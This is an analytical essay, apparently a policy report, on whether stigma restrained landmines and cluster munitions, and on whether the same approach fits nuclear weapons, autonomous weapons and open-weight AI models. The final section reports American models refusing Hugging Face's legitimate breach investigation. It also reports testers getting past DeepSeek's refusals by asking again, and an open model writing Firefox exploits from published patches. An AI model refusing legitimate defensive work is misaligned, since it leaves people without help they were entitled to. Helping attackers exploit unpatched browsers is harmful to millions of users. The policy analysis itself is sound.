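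Few statistical studies test whether either treaty changed the use of the weapons, and there seem to be none for cluster munitions. The main study on mines, *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, pairs governments with the armed groups they were fighting in about 20 countries between 2000 and 2009. Geneva Call was trying to persuade rebels in all of these countries to renounce mines. The analysis of governments covers 310 observations, each for one government and one armed group in one year.

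They first compared mine use by signatories and non-signatories. Then they estimated decisions to sign and mine use together, to allow for hidden factors that affect both. In the table, a negative number means less use, and the number in brackets is the standard error, a measure of uncertainty.

| Relationship | Simple comparison | Allowing for who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Government joins the treaty, and its own mine use | −0.65 (0.23) | −0.55 (0.44) |
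| One more state ratifies, and a government's mine use | −0.038 (0.010) | −0.039 (0.011) |
| Armed group signs Geneva Call's deed, and its own mine use | 0.04 (0.31) | −1.02 (0.47) |

Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that the treaty's effect on governments disappears once they allow for which governments sign. That is a little too strong, because the adjustment hardly changed the estimate but made it more uncertain. For a government with a 50% chance of using mines in a given year, joining the treaty would cut the chance to about 26% on the simple estimate and 29% on the adjusted one. The 95% range for the adjusted figure runs from 8% to 62%, so the data are consistent with either a large effect or none.

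The row on ratification by other states is the most relevant to outsiders. Ten more ratifications would cut the same government's chance from 50% to about 35%. However, the number of ratifying states is the same for every government in a given year, and it rose for most of the period before levelling off after 2007. The drop could therefore reflect a spreading norm or anything else that changed in much the same way over those years, such as the spread of better weapons.

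The study has other limits. It counts improvised bombs as mines, even those a soldier sets off by remote control, which the treaty allows. It does not cover the United States, Russia or China. It also found that democracies used mines more, although Gleditsch and colleagues had expected voters to make governments more careful.

The clearest effect is on armed groups, which cannot join the treaty. In a model that adjusts for which groups sign, those that signed the deed used mines less. *Rebels against mines?*, a thesis comparing three rebel groups in the Philippines, also found more restraint where a group was seeking legitimacy. Reputation seems to influence actors that badly want recognition, which the United States and Russia already have.

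### How much does the public mind?

Stigma could also restrain a government through its own voters. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested this for several weapons, though not for mines, in *Too brutal for war*. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was at war with China and Russia, and that the United States was considering an attack on an enemy arms factory. Each person rated 20 possible attacks from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval). The attacks varied at random in target country, weapon, chance of success and number of deaths.

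| Change in the proposed attack | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cluster munitions instead of ordinary weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapons instead of ordinary weapons | −0.73 |
| Nuclear weapons instead of ordinary weapons | −0.91 |
| "Massive" instead of "some" casualties | −0.57 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

Americans objected to cluster munitions themselves, even when the expected deaths were the same. But this objection was about a third as strong as the one to chemical weapons, and a better chance of success offset most of it. Fewer than a third of respondents strongly supported a ban on cluster munitions, compared with more than two-thirds for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This helps explain why Biden's transfers to Ukraine did him so little political harm at home.

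The sample came from an online panel with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, so it may not represent the country exactly. Surveys of this kind may also understate the norm. *Breaking Bad* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen 2021) found that merely asking Americans to state a preference about war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of their country's obligations in war. A mild public reaction also does not rule out a stronger one among allied governments or investors, who have put more pressure on Washington over these weapons than voters have.

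### Signs that governments feel the norm

Supporters of the stigma account mostly cite what governments say and do about the weapons. Suppliers deny sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. The United States never admitted the 2009 strike in Yemen. For more than two decades, American presidents did not leave decisions about mines to field commanders. Governments that keep mines usually accept the humanitarian argument but say their own circumstances are special. China told the treaty's members in 2003 that it applauded their objective. This behavior would make little sense if governments saw mines and cluster munitions as ordinary weapons like artillery shells.

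These signs show that disapproval matters to governments, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it changed a decision. Secrecy can even be evidence that it did not, because a government that secretly uses a banned weapon fears exposure, but not enough to stop using it. Similarly, moving approval up to the president changes conduct only if the president refuses requests or commanders stop making them. No refusal of a request to use mines is publicly known, and there would be no record of requests that commanders chose not to make.

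There is also a risk that if open restraint and hidden use both count as evidence for the norm, only open and unapologetic use could count against it. In 2011 there were unconfirmed allegations that American forces had used mines in Afghanistan. Bower suggested that even if the allegations were true, the lack of confirmation would partly reflect a wish to hide the use, which would show respect for the norm. Pentagon records later revealed the use of a single mine.

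Better evidence would be a record of officials who judged the weapon useful, had it available and rejected it because of the likely reaction. Textron's decision to stop production comes close, though falling orders also played a part. There is no comparable public record of a battlefield decision.

The mines near Shiraz could provide evidence that stigma caused the restraint. If they were American, a commander wanted a minefield and had a system that can scatter both antipersonnel and anti-tank mines, at a time when American policy allowed both. Proof that the load contained only anti-tank mines would suggest that someone had deliberately left out antipersonnel mines, the kind banned by treaty. Even then, the reason might have been military, since the likely targets were vehicles.

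### What the years since 2022 imply

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine greatly raised the value of landmines and cluster munitions for some governments and hardly changed it for others, so it is the closest thing to an experiment on what caused the restraint.

Restraint weakened first where the military threat rose most. Ukraine used mines while still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, the United States supplied it with both mines and cluster munitions, and the members that left the treaty all border Russia. Governments further away had less difficulty keeping to the ban. Denmark, for example, has no land border with Russia. When opposition parties there proposed leaving the treaty in December 2025 and called the ban "naïve", the foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, rejected the idea, according to ICRC's *Why Nordic governments must uphold the global ban on anti-personnel mines* (2026).

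| Explanation of the earlier restraint | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma strong enough to outweigh serious military need | Restraint survives a threat of invasion | Ukraine laid mines and five members left |
| Stigma as a real but limited cost | Restraint fails under threat and lasts elsewhere | Broadly this |
| The weapons had lost their value | No army returns to them | Russia and Ukraine laid mines on a large scale |
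| Armies had substitutes | Restraint fails when substitutes run short | True of cluster shells, but drones did not end mine-laying |
| Too few suitable wars | Use returns with a major ground war | It did |
| Members had already stopped and gave up little | Those that still want the weapons leave when threatened | Five left, and Finland plans to rebuild its stockpile |

The easiest explanations to reject are that the stigma was strong and that the weapons had no value. It is much harder to choose between a limited stigma and a lack of suitable wars, because under either one we would expect restraint to fail where the threat is greatest. In 2011 Bower cited Finland, Poland and Lebanon as evidence of the norm's strength, because they had dangerous neighbours and still did not use mines to defend their borders. Finland and Poland have since joined the treaty and then left it, so their restraint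 depended at least partly on how dangerous Russia seemed, which is consistent with both explanations.

Lebanon, by contrast, joined the landmine ban in 2026 despite its conflict with Israel, so threat alone does not determine whether a state accepts the ban. Lebanon has spent years clearing mines and submunitions from its own land, and mines would do little against Israeli aircraft.

Politics may also have pushed some governments out of the treaty faster than military need would have. The Wilson Center's *Debate Over Ottawa Treaty Resurfaces in Finland Amid Russian Aggression* reports that countries with hostile neighbours see mines as a strong deterrent. But *Withdrawal symptoms* says that Finland left against the advice of its own defence forces. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* finds the military arguments for withdrawal vague and suggests that governments mainly wanted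 to signal that they would do whatever it takes. If so, the stigma had partly reversed in those countries, and politicians who defended the ban risked looking weak.

Stigma probably changed some decisions in peacetime, when governments had little to lose by yielding to it. The case for this is strongest for US purchases of mines and statements about them after 1997, and weakest for the use of either weapon in battle, where few states outside the treaties are known to have given up a clear military advantage.

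### Has either ban become customary law?

The same uncertainty about motives affects the legal dispute over whether a ban has become customary law, which would also bind states that never joined. If governments left mines in storage only because they had no use for them, their restraint would not help to create a legal rule.

The case for a customary ban on mines looked strongest around 2011, when Myanmar was the only government known to be laying them. Bower found that virtually every state outside the treaty had accepted that mines were a serious humanitarian problem, and that only Myanmar and Uzbekistan seemed to have said nothing specific in support of the treaty's aims. Nepal, which had not joined the treaty and had used mines itself, called their use "an act of severe criminal nature". No state had yet voted against the annual UN resolution.

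Supporters of this view can also account for some violations, because a state that denies using a forbidden weapon or claims an exception implicitly accepts that a rule exists. Bower thinks the opposition at the time was not open and consistent enough to stop a new rule from forming. If a rule had formed by then, it would still bind Russia, because Russia did not vote against the UN resolution until 2023.

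Opponents answer that sharing a humanitarian aim is different from accepting a legal duty. China called a complete ban an "ultimate goal", which implies that mines were lawful in the meantime. The United States promised to eliminate the humanitarian risks from mines while insisting that it could use them in some circumstances. Large military powers, whose practice counts most, also kept millions of mines.

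The withdrawals have further weakened the case that customary international law bans antipersonnel mines. The five governments evidently believed that it does not, because leaving the treaty would not have given them the right to lay mines if customary law already forbade it. Other members expressed regret and concern but treated withdrawal as a way for a state to free itself from the ban. On the current evidence, a general customary ban is unlikely to exist.

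A customary ban on cluster munitions is even less likely than one on landmines. The convention has fewer members, and far more outsiders reserve the right to make the weapon. *What You Need to Know* (Pomper 2024) counts 23 NATO members among the parties, but not Russia, Ukraine or the United States, the three governments most involved in using or supplying cluster munitions in Ukraine. All three have acted as if the weapon itself were lawful. The United States defended its transfers by citing low failure rates and Ukraine's promise not to fire the shells into cities. Both arguments are about how an army may use cluster munitions, and assume that some use is lawful.

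## Has the method worked against other weapons?

Campaigners have since used the same method against nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The nuclear campaign won a treaty in 2017 that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013 and has not yet produced a treaty.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

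Much of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons follows the Mine Ban Treaty. Members of the nuclear treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to make, possess or use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They also may not threaten to use the weapons or let another country station them on their territory. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the treaty at the UN, and it took effect in January 2021. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands, which voted against the treaty.

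The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) led the effort and concentrated on what the weapons do to people (Human Rights Watch, *Growing international movement against killer robots*, 2017). In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer credit ICAN with reviving the scientific evidence of that harm and drawing the public back into the nuclear debate. ICAN could also call on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and people who had lived near test sites.

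ICAN's supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon, but hoped to put pressure on them through allies and companies. Several NATO countries host American nuclear bombs, and a host that joined the treaty would have to send them back, as Norway and Britain had done with American cluster munitions. Private companies build many of the missiles and submarines, so banks and pension funds could refuse to finance those companies. The ban on threats also challenges deterrence directly, because the treaty forbids even promising to answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

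The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they would never join the treaty. They also rejected any claim that it could contribute to customary law, which makes it harder to argue later that an unwritten ban binds them.

### What has changed since 2017

Some investors have stopped financing companies that make nuclear weapons. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its holdings in them, citing social and international changes. ICAN and the Dutch group PAX counted 260 banks and funds financing such companies in early 2025, down from 338 in 2021. But some European investors have relaxed their rules on arms companies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. There is also no sign that a lack of money has delayed a nuclear weapons programme.

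Official language has shifted too. In November 2022 the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier, so they may have influenced the wording, although Russia's threats over Ukraine gave the other governments reason enough to adopt it. Rhetorical entrapment seems to have had little effect on Russia, which accepted the declaration but two years later widened the circumstances in which its published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons.

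Debate among American allies went further for a while. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the nuclear ban treaty's members in 2022, though none planned to join. At the third meeting, in March 2025, no NATO member took part even as an observer. That same month, the Baltic and Polish ministers recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Fear of Russia probably explains both.

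Stigma has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 14,935 warheads at the start of 2017 and 12,241 at the start of 2025. The total fell because the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads they had already retired. China's stockpile grew from about 270 to about 600 over the same period, and in 2021 Britain raised the limit on its own stockpile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

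Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York in late November and early December 2026. They pledged to challenge "the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), which counted 101 states that have signed or joined. That is just over half of the world's states, but 21 fewer than voted for the text in 2017. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the conference agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

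Supporters can fairly answer that the treaty has been in force for less than six years, and that the stigma against other weapons took decades to build. They can also point out that five nuclear powers do no better under a treaty they have joined. Those five promised to pursue disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and disputes blocked progress at that treaty's review conference in 2026.

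Disapproval of using nuclear weapons was already very strong before the 2017 treaty banning them. No state has used one in war since 1945, and the treaty did not exist for the first 72 years of that period. Its new contribution is to stigmatise possession. But giving up nuclear weapons is a greater sacrifice than giving up mines, because nuclear weapons deter even while they are in storage, whereas stored mines do little for their owner.

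### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons began among academics, a group of whom formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the subject. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London in April 2013. Its organisers, many of whom had worked on the mine and cluster munition bans, wanted a ban before autonomous weapons caused mass harm.

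Members of the CCW, the consensus forum that had failed to ban mines and cluster munitions, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* observed that the mine and cluster munition campaigns had each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed through two review conferences. That campaign later stayed through a third review conference.

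Support grew during those years. In 2020, 30 CCW members backed the call for a ban. Later, according to the ICRC, 164 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the need to address the dangers of autonomous weapons, though it did not commit them to a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it.

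The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC had called for a treaty by the end of 2026. They wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict (Jurist, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November open negotiations on a binding protocol. Four of the seven had helped Norway run the talks on cluster munitions.

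The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any discussion has to weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections. Because the CCW decides by consensus, either country could block the proposal.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account of the closed sessions relies on what delegates told him.

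| When | What the text would have had governments do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" proposed in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
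| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected until the end to the word "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions. The decision of 21 November gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, defended the result as a significant step after more than ten years of discussion. He told AFP that the next step should be to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which governments could regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate". Thöni has a point, since the experts previously had to produce only a set of elements that an instrument might contain, and they must now develop the instrument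 itself. But the new mandate again requires consensus at the end, so the two governments that weakened it can also weaken or block whatever the experts write.

### Does the landmine model fit?

Six years before the Geneva decision, Rosert and Sauer argued that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied the mine ban too closely. They compared these weapons with mines and with blinding lasers, which CCW members banned in 1995, before any army used them widely.

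Their main objection is that autonomy is a function rather than a kind of weapon. Designers can add it to almost any drone, missile or vehicle, and a soldier can switch it on for one part of a mission and off for another. Stigma usually depends on a sharp line between the forbidden thing and everything else, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a pilot flies by remote control, because the difference is in the software.

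The campaign also lacked the evidence that had stigmatized mines. In 2020 it had no photographs of victims, no data showing a worldwide crisis, and no typical injury to point to. Mines tear off limbs and lasers blind, but autonomous drones kill with ordinary explosives or bullets. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the problem sound like science fiction, and opponents of a ban used this to dismiss the talks as premature.

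A third weakness lies in the campaigners' legal argument that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer pointed out in an earlier paper, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, that under this argument the weapons become acceptable as soon as engineers solve the problem. American policy on cluster munitions supports their warning, since the Pentagon responded to complaints about duds by ordering a more reliable shell.

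They recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control, which needs no list of banned objects. And they should try to persuade the CCW to decide by majority vote, since its rules do not strictly require consensus. In 2020 they thought leaving the CCW was too risky because no influential government had taken the lead, as Canada did on mines and Norway on cluster munitions.

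### The campaigners' reply

The campaign has largely accepted the point about categories. It had already proposed a duty of human control in a 2019 paper, and it later welcomed an ICRC plan that sorts weapons by how they work. According to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, the plan would ban unpredictable systems and systems that target people, and would set rules to keep all others under human control.

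The mine ban gives campaigners a good argument that a treaty can prohibit a function, because the ban covers a mine like Russia's MOB only when soldiers set it up for a victim to trigger. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and a pressure-plate mine does this crudely.

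Still, most antipersonnel mines are easy to recognise, and a clearance team can photograph one and trace it to a factory. Investigators who recover the wreckage of a drone may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose its last target. Without evidence of that choice, a government that broke the rule would be hard to expose.

Campaigners also reject the claim that the danger is still in the future. The ICRC wrote in August 2026 that autonomous weapons are already a reality. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said after the Geneva decision that the technology is "being deployed on the battlefield". Activists know of only a few cases in which armed drones have struck targets independently, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the weapons are not yet widely used. There is also a moral argument that a preventive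 ban is impossible if governments wait for many victims before they act.

Rosert and Sauer's advice on voting has not worked either. The CCW still decides by consensus, and consensus produced the weak result in Geneva.

### Victims, categories and military value

Three conditions are often said to favour a ban on a weapon: recorded victims, a clear category and modest military value. The table rates five weapons on these conditions, based on rough judgements.

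| Weapon | Recorded victims when talks began | Clear category | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Very few | Yes | Low | Ban in 1995, which the great powers joined |
| Antipersonnel mines | Very many | Yes | Modest in most wars | Ban in 1997, with wide restraint among outsiders until 2022 |
| Cluster munitions | Many | Yes, after long argument | Moderate | Ban in 2008, with weaker restraint among outsiders |
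| Nuclear weapons | Very many | Yes | Very high | Ban in 2017, with no visible effect on arsenals |
| Autonomous weapons | Few | No | High and probably growing | No treaty |

The ban on blinding lasers shows that a campaign can succeed without a long record of victims. People could easily imagine going blind, and the ICRC persuaded governments through four meetings of medical, legal and technical experts instead of a public campaign. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one. It gave up little, because the United States and Britain had insisted on a narrow text that covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances, guide bombs and damage an enemy's sensors.

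Nuclear weapons show the opposite. Their victims are among the best documented of any weapon, and nobody disputes what a nuclear weapon is. Both facts helped ICAN win a treaty banning the weapons, but they did not make the states that own them give anything up. Documented victims and a clear definition therefore seem to help mainly in getting a ban written. Whether powerful states that haven't joined then follow it depends more on how much they want the weapon.

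Autonomous weapons need fewer operators, react faster than a person can, and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. The war in Ukraine has made these advantages more important. The United States and Russia would have had strong reasons to resist a ban even if campaigners had defined these weapons perfectly.

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and the conditions are not independent. Campaigners against mines worked to persuade governments that the weapon had little military value, so the low value governments placed on it was partly a result of the campaign. The choice of forum also complicates the comparison. The nuclear ban passed by a vote, while the talks on autonomous weapons stayed in the CCW, where one government can block any decision. Løvold argues that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. They could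 probably write a treaty outside the CCW without American or Russian consent, but, as with the nuclear ban, the states with the strongest interest in the weapons could stay out.

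## How far do open-weight models resemble landmines?

Campaigners could fairly compare open-weight models to landmines, because a soldier who lays a mine cannot choose who steps on it, and a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who runs them or why. But mines differed in having many known victims, modest military value and a simple physical definition. Armies that wanted minefields also had to keep laying them, whereas a developer has to publish a dangerous model only once.

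### What can anyone download now?

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Moonshot AI leads overall with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. Other leading developers include Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon leads among American companies with Ergo, which it released on 1 December, and Meta has also published models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. For each open model, he counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Barry made a similar comparison of hacking skills for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

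Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. On three new ranges, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No open-weight model had reached that level before.

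| Ability | Leading open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Overall, American models only | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | About 5 months when its weights came out |

The lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag could be longer.

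Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is far too much for a home computer, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy enough machines. The hardware needed to match a given model also shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best systems within a year.

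### Few visible victims

Campaigners against mines could show governments photographs of amputees and hospital records, but most of the harm feared from open-weight models has not happened yet. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) writes that attackers already use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. But he had seen little evidence that they routinely use it to create zero-days, which are attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

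Even after a serious attack, campaigners might be unable to trace the harm to a particular model. Researchers in Ukraine identified Russian mines from photographs and factory markings. But someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer, and investigators may not be able to tell from the stolen files or broken network which model helped, or whether any did. Without that evidence, a developer can deny responsibility much more easily than a mine manufacturer can.

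States banned blinding lasers without a long list of victims. A similar ban on releasing dangerous models would be harder to achieve, because a cyberattack that a model made somewhat easier is harder to picture than blindness, and because the developer would be giving up its best product.

### How much risk does a release add?

The dispute is mainly about marginal risk, the harm that publishing a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary hacking tools. A model that is very good at hacking may add little marginal risk if attackers already had equally good help.

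People who think open-weight models add little risk can point first to evidence that they are less capable than closed ones. In July 2026 Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Defenders therefore usually have better tools, and have them earlier, than anyone relying on open weights.

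They can also say that criminals have little need for new flaws. Sanabria argues that opportunistic attackers do well enough with flaws that are years old, because so many organisations have never fixed them. He had not seen any rise in the use of zero-days by September 2026. If attackers already have enough ways in, a model that finds new ones changes little.

Open models also help defenders, for whom a model that refuses every request resembling an attack is of little use. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after American models had refused to help.

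These are good arguments about the recent past, but the gap between open and closed models has narrowed even as the best closed models have improved quickly. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. AISI's December results suggest that the lag has since stayed about the same. Even with a constant lag, more dangerous abilities reach the public every few months as closed models improve. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading closed models in July, but by November anyone could download a successor that matched a leading closed model from June.

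The most concrete evidence of growing risk comes from a controlled test of GLM-5.3. Firefox is open-source, so its developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code, find the flaw and attack browsers that have not been updated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim, and more than 200 million people use Firefox.

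A closed model might be able to do the same work, but its developer can watch for suspicious requests, block them and close the customer's account. Open-weight developers mostly rely on training the model to refuse, and someone with the weights can often undo that training. Sometimes they don't need to undo it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A refusal rate does not show that a model could help anyone build a biological weapon, so the biological evidence is weaker than the evidence on hacking.

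Cost may matter as well. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model got less far into the network, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, which is useful to an attacker who needs only one success.

AISI's July tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. The December tests used new ranges with stronger security, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest one.

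Both sides seem partly right, because there is strong evidence that open models can do more harm than they could a year ago but little evidence that attackers have done more harm with them. Sanabria himself expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. The lack of visible damage so far is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the next few releases will do.

Judging each release only against the one before it is also misleading, because several small advances could add up to a large one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made it pointless to restrict access to powerful closed ones. A developer could use the same argument to defend publishing a model when rivals have already published one almost as capable.

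### A product that many people want

Few civilians needed mines, so few lost anything when their governments gave up the weapons. Open-weight models have millions of potential civilian users. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending private data to a supplier. A business can adapt a model to a specific task and keep using it for years, because no other company can withdraw or change its copy. AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also uses them for some of its safety research.

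Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives more examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand has been building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants where there is no signal. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, though it also makes Firefox, the browser that GLM-5.3 attacked.

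Open models can also cost less. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much for that model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model that scores only slightly higher on one widely used index. Because other companies can run published weights, no single supplier can raise the price at will. Governments that do not want to depend on American or Chinese companies have a similar reason to favour open models.

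Most of these benefits do not require a dangerous model, however. A program can recognise cassava disease without being able to attack a browser, so a norm against only the riskiest releases would not affect most open models. Benefits and dangers are harder to separate in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. Hugging Face, for example, needed a model with the kind of skill that worries AISI.

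Instead of publishing a model's weights, a developer can also sell access through its own service, where it can still monitor users. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it released the weights. Selling access earns the developer income and gives customers most of what the model can do, but customers lose privacy and independence. This arrangement resembles the explosive charges that the Mine Ban Treaty allows when a watching soldier fires them, which do part of a mine's job while a person stays in control.

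### Where does a release become dangerous?

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off. An expert who examines a device can usually determine this, though weapons such as Russia's MOB require a closer look. The Convention on Cluster Munitions relies partly on more arbitrary limits on the number and weight of submunitions, but anyone can check these by counting and weighing.

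A norm against dangerous releases would need a capability threshold. Weights are a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how much a model would help an attacker. Testers have to run the model on tasks, and the result depends on which tasks they choose and how hard they try. AISI thinks its July results slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its methods to get the most out of them, and people who download a model can spend years doing so.

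Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how open this is to dispute. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. The company then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
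|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. The release stayed within the existing limit when measured against DeepSeek's model, but it solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 only about three months later. In AISI's tests, it was clearly more capable than every earlier open model, even with the material removed. Moonshot and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the release was responsible or dangerous.

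A relative threshold, which allows the release of any model no more capable than those already available, is easy for developers to accept, but it lets the least careful developer set the limit for everyone else. An absolute threshold avoids this but needs agreement on a test, and any fixed test loses meaning as defences change. If Firefox delivered its fixes to users on the day it published them, the attack that GLM-5.3 carried out would no longer work, and the unchanged model would be less dangerous. Antipersonnel mines differ in this respect, because better hospitals do not make them safe.

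Negotiators on cluster munitions made progress by treating all of them as banned and asking governments to justify exclusions. That approach would suit open-weight models poorly, because the great majority are useful and few are likely to help with mass harm. A campaign could instead ask developers to show that a model is safe before publishing it, but only if its general ability exceeds some level. That would shift the burden of proof to developers without presuming that every small speech model is dangerous, although governments would still have to agree on the level.

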